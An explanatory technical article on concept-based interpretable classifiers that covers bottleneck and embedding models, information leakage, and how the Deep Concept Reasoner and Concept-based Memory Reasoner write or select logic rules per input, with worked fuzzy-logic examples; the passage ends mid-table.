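# Concept models that write and run a logic rule for each input

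## Why would a network write a rule instead of predicting the label directly?

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts a label from properties a person can name. Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to a label such as "banana", through millions of internal numbers that stand for nothing in particular. A concept-based model first estimates whether the picture shows something yellow, round or soft, and then computes the label from those estimates. Since 2023, some of these models have also produced a short logical rule for each input, such as "yellow and not round". A fixed procedure evaluates the rule on the estimates to get the label.

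When a network writes a rule and then runs it to predict the label, the explanation should match the calculation, because the rule is a step in the computation. Many other explanation methods probe a finished, opaque network from outside and approximate what it does. Writing a rule is a roundabout way to classify fruit, though, and the reasons for doing it come from problems with a simpler design.

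### The concept bottleneck

The simpler design has two parts. A concept encoder, usually a large neural network, takes the raw input and outputs one number per concept. A label predictor takes only those numbers and outputs the label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design after its narrow layer of concepts, because everything the label predictor gets from the input must pass through that layer. Researchers had already built versions for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks then overtook them in accuracy.

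*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) uses the toy task of recognising a banana from the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". Given a photo, the encoder might output 0.1 for soft, 0.2 for round and 0.9 for yellow. These concept values are the model's estimates of whether each concept is present. The label predictor can be as simple as a weighted sum of these values, with a positive weight on yellow and a negative one on round, so anyone can see why the score for "banana" is high.

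A soft concept value can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A hard value is the soft one rounded to 0 or 1, so the banana above gets 0 for soft, 0 for round and 1 for yellow. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) call a model hard if its label predictor accepts only rounded values at test time.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct a predicted concept, which is called a concept intervention. If the encoder puts "round" at 0.2 but a person can see that the fruit is an orange, they can change the value to 1 and rerun the label predictor. Koh and colleagues had radiologists in mind, who might notice that a supposed bone spur on an x-ray is an artefact of the image.

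In tests by Koh and colleagues, predicting concepts first and then the label did not reduce accuracy much. In grading the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck model had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% with its two parts trained together and 24.0% with them trained separately.

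Those test cases are favorable, however. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts to assign the arthritis grade. For the birds, Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so every crow in the data is labeled as having black wings if most crows are. Each species therefore has its own fixed set of attributes, and the concepts describe the label completely by construction, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

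### When the concepts leave something out

A yellow courgette, like a banana, isn't round, and it may be about as firm as an unripe banana. All three concept values then match, so any label predictor that uses only these concepts has to give both the same answer. The concept set "soft, round, yellow" is therefore incomplete, because it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. Formally, a set is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that once you know the concepts C, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y.

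Concept sets are usually incomplete outside benchmarks, because annotating every training example with every concept is expensive and someone has to think of the right concepts beforehand. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and trained a bottleneck model whose label predictor learned from the true concept annotations alone. It identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a second model that had the same 22 concepts plus 500 extra neurons with no assigned meaning.

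A concept model can also lose accuracy when its concepts contain all the information needed, if its label predictor is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows this limit of weighted sums with the label "exactly one of these two concepts is present", which no choice of weights can compute. A neural network could compute it, but would make the step from concepts to label opaque again, when people wanted to be able to read that step.

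So far accuracy and readability pull against each other. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to escape by giving each concept more room. Instead of one number, "yellow" gets a concept embedding, a vector of many numbers computed afresh for each input. Their construction goes like this:

1. For each concept the network computes two vectors from the photo, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent.
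2. A small scoring function looks at both vectors and outputs the usual concept value p, between 0 and 1.
3. The concept's embedding is the blend p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).
4. The embeddings of all concepts, laid end to end, go to the label predictor.

An intervention sets p to 0 or 1, which replaces the blend with one of the two pure vectors. During training, the method also does this to a random quarter of the concepts, using their true values, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

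Embedding models recovered the accuracy that bottleneck models lose when their concepts are incomplete. In a synthetic task called Dot, the label is whether two hidden arrows point the same way, but the concepts only record whether each arrow agrees with its own reference arrow, so they are deliberately insufficient to determine the label. Embedding models beat both hard and soft bottleneck models on this task by up to 45%. On a set of celebrity faces with 6 concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model was 5% more accurate than a network of the same size trained without concepts.

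The drawback of concept embeddings is that the label predictor works on numbers nobody can read. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of "yellow" as [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …]. A weight on the third entry explains nothing, since the third entry has no meaning. A decision tree over such entries is no better, even though decision trees are usually easy to read. The vectors also contain more than finer shades of the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that birds of the same type sat close together in the embedding for "has white wings", so the vector for wing colour also held a good deal of information about species.

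### Leakage and side channels

Leakage is information about the label that a concept's representation contains beyond the concept's meaning. For example, the vector for "white wings" leaks if a classifier can use it to distinguish a gull from a tern but could not do so from wing colour alone.

Concepts represented as single numbers also have this problem, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a concept encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. Then they froze the encoder and trained a label predictor to say whether a digit is odd or even from those two soft values alone. The concepts were deliberately useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

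A soft value depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it partly records where the image sits among all the images. In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had concept labels for only two. Trained end to end, it scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A network given the true hard values of the same two concepts scored 0.875. The model's soft values for those two concepts had also carried information about the third.

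Rounding helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard values can leak information too. They found that, on the digit images, even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more information about the data than one might expect. Leakage occurs because training rewards a representation for predicting its concept and doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that in the worst case a concept's representation could encode the whole input and still satisfy the training objective.

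A side channel is any path by which information from the input reaches the label without passing through the concept values. Two examples are the 500 extra neurons in the bird experiment and concept embeddings that feed the label predictor.

Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Almudévar and colleagues want to train it away, because correcting a leaky concept may change other information along with it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, which is convincing when the concepts lack information that the label requires. A model can then match an opaque network only by getting that information from somewhere else. Without leakage, the model would be readable but would misclassify courgettes. The open questions are where to let the extra information in and whether the part that people read is still meaningful afterwards.

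### Let the network choose the rule, and let logic run it

In the Deep Concept Reasoner, proposed by Barbiero and colleagues, neural networks use the extra information in the concept embeddings only to write a rule, not to predict the label directly. A plain logical procedure then evaluates the rule on the concept values, which are readable numbers from 0 to 1. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner of 2024 also separates these two steps, but its network picks the rule from a learned rulebook. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a 2025 lecture on both designs, Barbiero calls the steps neural generation and interpretable execution.

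A rule here is a conjunction, meaning a set of conditions joined by "and" that must all be true for the rule to be true. Each condition is a concept or its negation. For the banana, the rule is "yellow and not round". Each concept has one of three roles: yellow is positive, round is negative, and soft is irrelevant because bananas can be soft or firm.

Ordinary logic knows only true and false, while the encoder outputs numbers like 0.9. Fuzzy logic extends the same operations to every number from 0 to 1. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, so a round value of 0.2 gives a "not round" of 0.8. For "and" there are several choices, and two of them matter for these models:

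- The product version multiplies the conditions. "Yellow and not round" becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- The minimum version takes the smallest. The same rule becomes min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

An irrelevant concept counts as 1, which changes neither the product nor the minimum. When every value is 0 or 1, both agree with ordinary logic. With values in between, they differ more as rules get longer. Ten conditions at 0.9 each give about 0.35 under the product and 0.9 under the minimum. The product equals the probability that all conditions hold if the concepts are independent. The minimum depends only on the weakest condition. Barbiero and colleagues used the minimum in their experiments, whereas the worked example for the Concept-based Memory Reasoner in Barbiero's lecture uses the product.

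Fuzzy truth values let the whole system train together. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, which require feedback on whether the output got slightly better or worse. Strict true-or-false logic doesn't provide this feedback, because a small change in a condition usually changes nothing. With fuzzy logic, the error in the final label can flow back through the rule to the networks that produced it.

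A network that writes a rule for each input can also separate the courgette from a firm banana, which a single fixed formula over soft, round and yellow can't do. Given the courgette, it might output "yellow and round" as the condition for being a banana. The courgette's yellow value is 0.9 and its round value is 0.2, the same as the banana's, so the product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the model correctly answers that this is not a banana. Anyone can check the multiplication, but the network separated the two when it chose the rule, using information outside the three concepts. The rule also makes no sense as a description of bananas, which aren't round.

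That example is hypothetical, but nothing in the basic design rules it out. Debot and Marra therefore classify both reasoners as side-channel models, with the choice of rule as the side channel. They separate two conditions that people often combine under the word "interpretable". The first is that a person can read the function that turns concepts into the label, and the second is that everything that goes into that function has a meaning a person can check. A logic rule meets the first condition, but the path that selects the rule doesn't meet the second.

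This design raises three questions. The first is whether choosing a rule for each input recovers all the accuracy that a readable label predictor loses, or whether an opaque network is still more accurate. The second is about faithfulness. When the rule comes out true, did its concepts decide the label, or had the network in effect already decided it by picking that rule? The third is about control. A rule that appears only when an input arrives is hard to inspect in advance, so can anyone check what the model will do before deploying it, and change a rule that is wrong?

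## How does the Deep Concept Reasoner write and run a rule?

The Deep Concept Reasoner replaces the label predictor of a concept model. It takes a concept value from 0 to 1 and a concept embedding for each concept in an input. Barbiero and colleagues mostly got both from a concept embedding model, a design by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that blends a "present" vector with an "absent" one.

### Two small networks for each label

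Each label has its own pair of networks, which write its rule. For "banana", the polarity network takes the embedding of one concept and outputs a number from 0 to 1. An output near 1 puts the concept in the rule as it stands ("yellow"), and an output near 0 negates it ("not round"). The relevance network takes the same embedding and also outputs a number from 0 to 1, which is near 0 if the rule should ignore the concept. Both networks are small, with two layers.

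The polarity network for "banana" applies the same weights to the embedding of every concept, such as "soft", "round" and "yellow", so it can distinguish concepts only by their embeddings. This is one reason the design needs embeddings. If the network received only concept values, it would have to assign the same polarity to any two concepts with a value of 0.9.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, tested the reasoner as a label predictor with only the concept values as input. On photographs of 200 bird species, it scored 23 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that averages over species. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the same concepts, scored 46.

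Because the weights are shared across concepts, the number of concepts can change after training. Barbiero and colleagues trained a reasoner on the three most frequent attributes in a set of celebrity faces, then tested it on the third, fourth and fifth most frequent. The reasoner needed no modification, but the comparison models require a fixed list of inputs, so the researchers had to pad the missing ones with zeros. *CLMN* (2025), a language model, also uses polarity and relevance networks but has a separate pair for every combination of label and concept, so a new concept would need new networks.

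### From two numbers to a condition

Write c for the concept value, q for the polarity and r for the relevance. A literal is logicians' word for a concept or its negation, and the model computes how true each literal is. It runs the rule in three steps:

1. The literal is "q is equivalent to c", written q ⇔ c. It is true when the two agree, so a positive concept has to be present and a negative one has to be absent.
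2. The relevance filter is "not relevant, or the literal is true", written ¬r ∨ (q ⇔ c). An irrelevant concept passes the filter whatever its value.
3. The label is the conjunction of all the filtered literals, so every concept has to pass.

To run these steps on values between 0 and 1, Barbiero and colleagues used the minimum version of fuzzy logic, in which "or" takes the larger of two numbers. Equivalence means that q implies c and c implies q, and "a implies b" is the same as "not a, or b". Substituting these gives:

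- literal = min( max(1 − q, c), max(1 − c, q) )
- filtered literal = max(1 − r, literal)
- label score = the smallest filtered literal over all concepts

In the first formula, if the polarity q is above 0.5, the literal equals the concept value c, limited to the range from 1 − q to q. If q is below 0.5, the literal equals 1 − c, limited to the range from q to 1 − q. The rule therefore negates the concept when q is below 0.5, and the concept can affect the literal less as q gets closer to 0.5. When q is exactly 0.5, the literal is 0.5 whatever the concept value. The relevance r then sets a minimum, so with r = 0.1, the filtered literal can't fall below 0.9.

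### The banana in fuzzy numbers

Suppose the concept encoder processes a photo of a fairly ripe banana, and the two networks for "banana" produce the polarities and relevances below.

| | "soft" | "round" | "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept value c | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Polarity q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Relevance r | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| max(1 − q, c) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| max(1 − c, q) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
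| Literal (the smaller of the two) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Floor, 1 − r | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Filtered literal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The smallest filtered literal is 0.8, so the score for "banana" is 0.8. Rounded and written out, the rule is "yellow and not round".

The polarity network did not clearly favor "soft" or "not soft", so the literal is 0.5. That would have lowered the score to 0.5, but the low relevance of "soft" raises its value to 0.9, so it doesn't affect the result. The final score is 0.8, the value of the weakest condition, "not round". It would be the same for any value of "yellow" from 0.8 to 1.

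The same arithmetic applies to a concept intervention. If a person changes "round" from 0.2 to 1 and the rule stays the same, the literal for "round" drops to 0.1 and so does the score. In the full model the rule may also change, because correcting the value changes the embedding, and the networks may write a different rule from the new embedding.

Barbiero and colleagues also use the relevances to find a counterfactual, a small change to the concepts that would have changed the label. They invert the concepts' values one at a time, from most to least relevant, until the prediction flips. In the banana example, "round" is the most relevant concept, with a relevance of 0.9. Inverting its value from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the score to 0.2 (with the rule held fixed), which is enough to flip the prediction.

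### What sets the length of a rule

Shorter rules are easier to read, so the design makes the concepts compete for relevance. The relevance network outputs a raw score for each concept, and an activation function converts the scores into relevances:

1. A softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. One concept can only gain share if others lose it.
2. The function takes the logarithm g of each share.
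3. From each g it subtracts the average of all the g values, multiplied by a constant τ (tau) that the user chooses.
4. A sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.

The formula is r = sigmoid(g − τ × average of g). The open-source library PyTorch Concepts includes the same function as `soft_select` in *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.functional*.

This function gives the relevances in the banana example if the shares for "soft", "round" and "yellow" are 0.0085, 0.6864 and 0.3051 and τ is 1.22. The logarithms of the shares are −4.77, −0.38 and −1.19, and their average is −2.11. Multiplying the average by 1.22 gives −2.57, and subtracting that from each logarithm gives about −2.2, 2.2 and 1.4. The sigmoid turns these into 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8.

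With τ = 1, a concept's relevance is above 0.5 exactly when its logarithm is above the average. If the scores are spread evenly around the average, this selects about half of the concepts. Raising τ raises every relevance, because the logarithms are all negative and subtracting a more negative number gives a larger result. The following table changes only τ and keeps the banana's shares and literals the same.

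| τ | Relevance of "soft" | Relevance of "round" | Relevance of "yellow" | Score for "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

As τ grows, the rule filters out "soft" less, and its undecided literal comes to determine the score. A network trained at τ = 3 would learn other scores and a firmer polarity for "soft", so the table shows how the function behaves, not what a trained model would do.

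The last two rows follow a general pattern. The logarithm of a share is never above zero, so each logarithm is at least as large as the sum of them all, which is the number of concepts times their average. When τ is at least the number of concepts, every relevance is therefore at least 0.5, whatever the network has learned. The competition still ranks the concepts, but it can't remove any of them from the rule.

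Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 for their synthetic tasks, the celebrity faces and a set of molecules, none of which has more than 30 concepts. According to the formula, every concept should then be fully relevant. The rules they report for the synthetic tasks do contain all two or three concepts, but the rules for the molecules average about 14 of the 30. The formula can't produce that at τ = 100, so some other step must have shortened them, perhaps the conversion of fuzzy rules into printable ones.

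### Many rules fit the same label

If "yellow" is 1 and "round" is 0, the rules "yellow", "not round" and "yellow and not round" are all true and all give the right label for a banana. Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, point out that training for correct labels doesn't favor any of them. The reasoner can write a new rule for each input, so a rule only has to work for that input. A decision tree has less freedom because the same set of rules has to work for every input.

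In this design, only τ influences this choice. Debot and Marra tested three values of τ on pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is the sum of the digits and the 20 concepts are the ten possible digits in each position. For the sum 3, the reasoner wrote rules such as "the first digit is not a 7" when τ was 0.1. When τ was 10, its rules named the two correct digits and ruled out all the others.

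Label accuracy changed very little between these settings, although the rules ranged from useless to correct. Someone tuning τ therefore can't rely on accuracy and has to inspect the rules, which requires knowing beforehand what a sensible rule looks like. That is no problem for a sum of digits, but it is a weakness of the design when people want the model to find rules they don't already know.

### Training

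Gradient descent can train the whole model at once. PyTorch Explain's *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* does this with little code for exclusive-or, where the label is true if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concept encoder outputs concept values and eight-number embeddings, and the reasoning layer takes both as input. Training minimizes the concept error plus half the label error. "True" and "false" are separate labels, each with its own rule, and their scores need not add up to 1.

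In their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues instead trained in two stages. They first trained a concept embedding model, including its label predictor, and then trained the reasoner on the embeddings and concept values that model produced, for 3,000 passes over the data in most tasks. The rule networks therefore can't influence what the embeddings contain. But the first stage trained the embeddings to predict the label, so they already hold information about it, which makes the rule networks' task easier.

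Taking a minimum affects learning because only the smallest number gets any feedback. In the banana example, the score of 0.8 is 1 minus the value of "round". If the true label is "banana", training can raise the score only by adjusting the concept value for "round", so the polarity and relevance networks learn nothing about the label "banana" from this photo. In two-stage training, where the concept values are fixed, that label provides no feedback from the photo at all. The networks learn from photos in which their own outputs limit the score.

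Debot and Marra propose a variant that avoids this by multiplying the conditions instead of taking the smallest, so that all of them affect the score. It also replaces the two numbers with a single three-way choice between positive, negative and irrelevant. A concept can then be highly relevant with an undecided sign only if the model's choice is visibly split between positive and negative.

The Deep Concept Reasoner needs concepts that someone has annotated or found a way to discover, which Barbiero and colleagues list among its limitations. Their molecule dataset, labelled by whether each molecule causes mutations, had no concept annotations. They first trained an opaque graph neural network on the task, then grouped its internal vectors for individual atoms into 30 clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. A concept is present in a molecule if any of the molecule's atoms falls into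 that cluster. People then have to look at examples to work out what each cluster means. Some clusters turned out to be recognisable chemical structures.

### Training without concept labels

Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn its concepts and rules together from only the final labels. They used 30,000 pairs of handwritten digits, each labelled with the sum of the two digits but not the digits themselves. An image classifier produces ten values for each image, which makes 20 concepts, and the reasoner has 19 labels, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

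Without concept labels, the concept values can lose any clear meaning. In ordinary training, the error term for the concepts pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Without that term, the classifier may represent each digit by a pattern across its ten values, such as 0.3 in one position and 0.15 in another. The model could then predict the labels correctly even though its concept values were unreadable.

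The researchers made two changes to prevent this. First, they replaced the classifier's smooth output with Gumbel-softmax sampling, which draws one of the ten digits at random according to the predicted probabilities while still letting gradients through. The rest of the model then receives a single digit instead of a pattern of probabilities. By the end of training, the classifier is nearly certain of its answer, so the sampled digit is almost always the predicted one.

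The second change was an extra label predictor, a small ordinary network that predicts the sum from the concept values alone. Its error also counts towards the training objective, so the classifier has to put enough information into the concept values to determine the sum. Without this predictor, the reasoner could learn to get its information from the embeddings alone, leaving the concept values uninformative.

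This reached 97.4% accuracy on the digits, within one percentage point of systems that had the rules of addition built in. But the concepts came out without names. Slot 4 of the classifier might stand for the digit 7, so the researchers had to match slots to digits after training. That is easy with ten familiar digits, but it would be harder where nobody has a list of concepts to match against. The two changes push the concept values to be crisp and informative, but they don't make a concept correspond to something a person would recognise.

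### Joining the rules into one formula

Each rule explains the model's prediction for a single photo. To describe how the model treats a label in general, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules that the reasoner writes for the training data, round them to true-or-false logic and join them with "or". For two digits that add up to 17, the result is "the first is a 9 and the second is an 8, or the first is an 8 and the second is a 9".

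PyTorch Explain's version also reports how many inputs produced each rule, which helps identify accidental rules. Over 10,000 training pairs, the list for the digit task contains one false rule, equivalent to 3 + 6 = 8. It occurs once, while each correct rule occurs around a hundred times.

Barbiero and colleagues warn that this formula approximates the model's behaviour and may not match its exact reasoning. One reason is rounding. At τ = 0 in the table for τ, every relevance is below 0.5, so a rounded rule would have no conditions, yet "not round" still sets the fuzzy score at 0.8. But for the rules they checked against known answers, the rounded and fuzzy versions gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases.

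A bigger problem is that the joined formula doesn't record which rule applies to which input. Suppose the reasoner writes "yellow and not round" for bananas and, as in the earlier example, "yellow and round" for a courgette. The courgette isn't round, so the reasoner correctly rejects it. But the joined formula contains "yellow and not round", which is true of the courgette, so the formula classifies it as a banana. The reasoner separates the two fruits by choosing a different rule for each, which the formula leaves out.

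The formula also covers only the rules that appeared in the training data, and a new input can get a rule that never appeared there. Each concept can be positive, negative or irrelevant, so k concepts allow 3^k different conjunctions. Three concepts allow 27, which a person could read in a minute. The 112 concepts of the bird photographs allow about 10^53, and the design doesn't restrict which of them the networks can write.

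## How does the Concept-based Memory Reasoner choose a rule from a rulebook?

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns a short list of rules for each label during training and then keeps the list fixed. For each input, a neural network picks a rule from the list, and a logical procedure evaluates that rule on the concept values. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*.

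Debot and colleagues object that the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules don't exist until an input arrives. As a result, nobody can read the rules beforehand, an expert can't add a rule they know is good, and nobody can check in advance that the model will never call something blue an apple. The Deep Concept Reasoner can write any of about 10^53 rules for a bird species, whereas their new model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, has at most three to choose from.

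### The probabilistic model

The design is a probability model with four variables: the input x, the concepts c, the rule r and the label y, which is 1 or 0. It splits their joint probability into three factors:

p(c, r, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(r | x) · p(y | c, r)

- p(c | x) is the concept encoder. It gives each concept a probability, such as 0.9 for "red", and treats the concepts as independent of each other once the input is known.
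- p(r | x) is the rule selector. It gives the probability that a particular rule applies to this input.
- p(y | c, r) is the label predictor. It has nothing to learn and no uncertainty, because once the concepts and the rule are settled, the label is 1 if the rule is true and 0 if it is false.

The encoder and the selector receive the input, but the label predictor does not. So the photo can influence the label only by changing the concept values or by changing which rule applies, and the second route is the side channel.

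A rule in this model gives each concept one role, which is positive, negative or irrelevant. This single choice replaces the Deep Concept Reasoner's two numbers for polarity and relevance.

### From a stored vector to a readable rule

The model stores each rule as a vector of 100 to 1,000 numbers, called a rule embedding. Unlike concept embeddings, rule embeddings are the same for every input. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

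A small network, the decoder, turns a rule embedding into a rule. It outputs three scores for every concept, and a softmax converts them into probabilities for the three roles. Debot and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for "apple" and three concepts:

| Role | "red" | "square" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

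After training, the model keeps only the most likely role in each column, which gives "red and not square". This step tends to change little because the probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 by then. The decoder and the embeddings are then no longer needed, since they can be replaced by a list of rules short enough to write down.

The selector is also a small network. For each label, it outputs one score per rule, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Looking up stored items by giving each a weight is called attention over a memory. The "memory" in the model's name is the rulebook.

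### Two rules for an apple

Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has two rules, "red and not square" and "not red and table", where "table" means the object is on a table. The model might have learned the second from photos of green apples in kitchens. For a new photo, the encoder outputs 0.9 for red, 0.2 for square and 0.1 for table, and the selector gives the rules weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

To score a rule, the model multiplies one factor per concept: the concept's value if it is positive, 1 minus the value if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant. The label's score is the average of the rule scores, weighted by the selector:

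p(y = 1 | x) = sum over rules s of [ p(s | x) × product over concepts of these factors ]

| | "red and not square" | "not red and table" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Rule score | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Selector weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × score | 0.576 | 0.002 |

The score for "apple" is 0.578. It mixes two kinds of doubt, about what is in the photo and about which rule applies.

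With hard concept values, red becomes 1 for the photo, and square and table become 0. The rule "red and not square" scores 1, "not red and table" scores 0, and the label's score is 0.8. Every rule scores 0 or 1 when the concepts are hard, so the label's score is the total weight of the rules that are true. Debot and colleagues used hard values in all their experiments, for both their model and its competitors, because soft values can leak information.

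The selector therefore has a lot of influence. For example, a photo of a red ball that isn't on a table has the same hard concept values as the apple, and "red and not square" is true of it. If the selector gives that rule a weight of 0.1 and "not red and table" a weight of 0.9, the score for "apple" is 0.1, and the model correctly rejects the ball because the selector favored a rule that was bound to fail. Debot and colleagues prove that with three suitable rules a selector can imitate any yes-or-no classifier in this way. This helps accuracy but is a problem for anyone who wants the rule to be the reason for the label.

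Because the list of rules is fixed, one formula can describe the model's behaviour for a label. In the example, the formula is "apple if and only if the selector picks the first rule and the object is red and not square, or the selector picks the second rule and the object is not red and on a table". Unlike the Deep Concept Reasoner's joined formula, this one shows which rule applies to which input, but the selector's choice is the output of a network that nobody can read. The formula is exact when the selector picks a single rule for each input, and a program can check it before anyone deploys the model.

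### The training objective

Training uses examples with known concepts and a known label. For each example, it maximises the sum of two terms:

- the logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the true concept values, added up over the concepts
- log [ sum over rules s of p(s | x) × p(correct label | c, s) ]

The first term trains the concept encoder. The second trains the selector and the rulebook, and it needs the probability that each stored rule produces the correct label. Calculating this appears to take a lot of computation. The roles are still probabilities during training, so each rule embedding represents a probability distribution over every possible rule, and twenty concepts allow about 3.5 billion rules.

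The decoder's output makes the sum easy, because the roles are independent of each other once the embedding is known. A rule is true if every concept has a role that is compatible with its value. A concept that is present may be positive or irrelevant, and a concept that is absent may be negative or irrelevant. So the probability that the rule is true is a product with one factor per concept:

p(y = 1 | c, s) = product over concepts of [ p(irrelevant) + p(positive) if the concept is present, or p(negative) if it is absent ]

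For an object that is red, not square and not on a table, the role probabilities in the table above give (0.1 + 0.7) × (0.1 + 0.8) × (0.9 + 0.0) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. A rule drawn at random from this embedding would be true of the object 64.8% of the time. If the object is an apple, training raises this probability by making the compatible roles more probable. If it is not an apple, the probability of the correct label is 1 − 0.648 = 0.352, and training can raise it by changing the roles or by moving the selector's weight to a different rule.

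The product has one factor per concept for each rule, so the computation for an example grows with the number of concepts times the number of rules. The digit sums have 20 concepts and 20 rules, which gives 400 factors for each label. Training with the product can also adjust the role of every concept, not only that of the weakest condition.

The objective evaluates the rules on the true concept values, which the model won't have once it is in use. A rulebook trained only on true values may rely on concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. For restaurant reviews, birds and celebrity faces, Debot and colleagues therefore trained the rules on the encoder's hard predictions, so that the rules had to work despite its mistakes.

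### Making the rules describe their examples

A model can predict labels correctly without learning sensible rules. For example, a rule that treats every concept as irrelevant has no conditions, so it is always true. It gives the right label for every apple if the selector picks it only for apples. A fixed list limits the number of rules but doesn't by itself make them informative.

Debot and colleagues wanted each rule to be a prototype, meaning a typical case of the label. They took the idea from cognitive science, where Eleanor Rosch argued that people organise categories around typical members. Some earlier networks used images as prototypes, but a person shown a patch of pixels may not know what makes it typical. A prototype made of concepts, such as "red, not square", names the typical features directly.

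An additional term in the objective, the prototype regulariser, favours rules that match the concepts of the examples they are selected for. It is again a product over the concepts. The factor for a positive role is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, the factor for a negative role is the reverse, and the factor for an irrelevant role is always 0.5. The model multiplies this product by the label probability of the same rule.

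This example covers only the role of "red" in a rule that two apples both select. The label column gives the probability that the rule's condition on "red" holds for both apples.

| The two apples | Role of "red" | Label term | Prototype term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | Positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both red | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One red, one green | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
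| One red, one green | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One red, one green | Half positive, half negative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The model needs both the label term and the prototype term to give "red" the right role. If both apples are red, the label term is the same whether "red" is positive or irrelevant, and the prototype term makes the model choose positive. If the apples differ in colour, the prototype term can't distinguish an irrelevant concept from one whose role is undecided between positive and negative, but the label term can, and it makes "red" irrelevant.

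A concept enters a rule if it has the same value in all the examples that select the rule, and is left out if its value varies. This makes rules long. For two digits that add up to 3, the model learns the rule "the first digit is 2 and the second is 1" together with a negation for each of the other 18 digit concepts. The regulariser favours the most detailed rule that fits the examples, whereas the Deep Concept Reasoner could use just "the first digit is not a 7".

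### Why negative examples don't count

The prototype term applies only to examples where the label is true. A conjunction is true only if all its conditions hold, so a rule that correctly classifies an apple must match the apple on every relevant concept, and therefore also describes it.

When an example isn't an apple, predicting its label correctly conflicts with choosing a rule that describes it perfectly. The selected rule has to be false, and one failed condition is enough to make it so. A rule that described a red ball perfectly would be true of the ball, so the model would call it an apple. For negative examples, Debot and colleagues therefore switch off the term that rewards a close description. They raise it to the power of the label, which makes it 1 when the label is 0.

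As a result, the rules that reject an input don't have to make sense. In the rulebook for negative restaurant reviews, some rules require the food to be both good and bad. No review satisfies these rules, so the selector can choose one whenever a review isn't negative. Someone who asks why the model rejected an input may be shown one of these rules as the explanation. Debot and colleagues list the focus on positive explanations among the model's limitations.

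### The weight β

The label term and the prototype term can conflict, so the researchers raise the label probability to a power β (beta), which they choose for each dataset. With a large β, getting the label right matters more than describing the example.

Suppose the selector chooses the same rule for ten apples, nine red and one green, and can't choose a different rule for the green one. If β is below 8, maximising the two terms together gives "red" a positive role with probability (8 − β) / (10 + β) and an irrelevant role the rest of the time. If β is 8 or more, the role is always irrelevant.

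| β | Positive | Irrelevant | Role after training |
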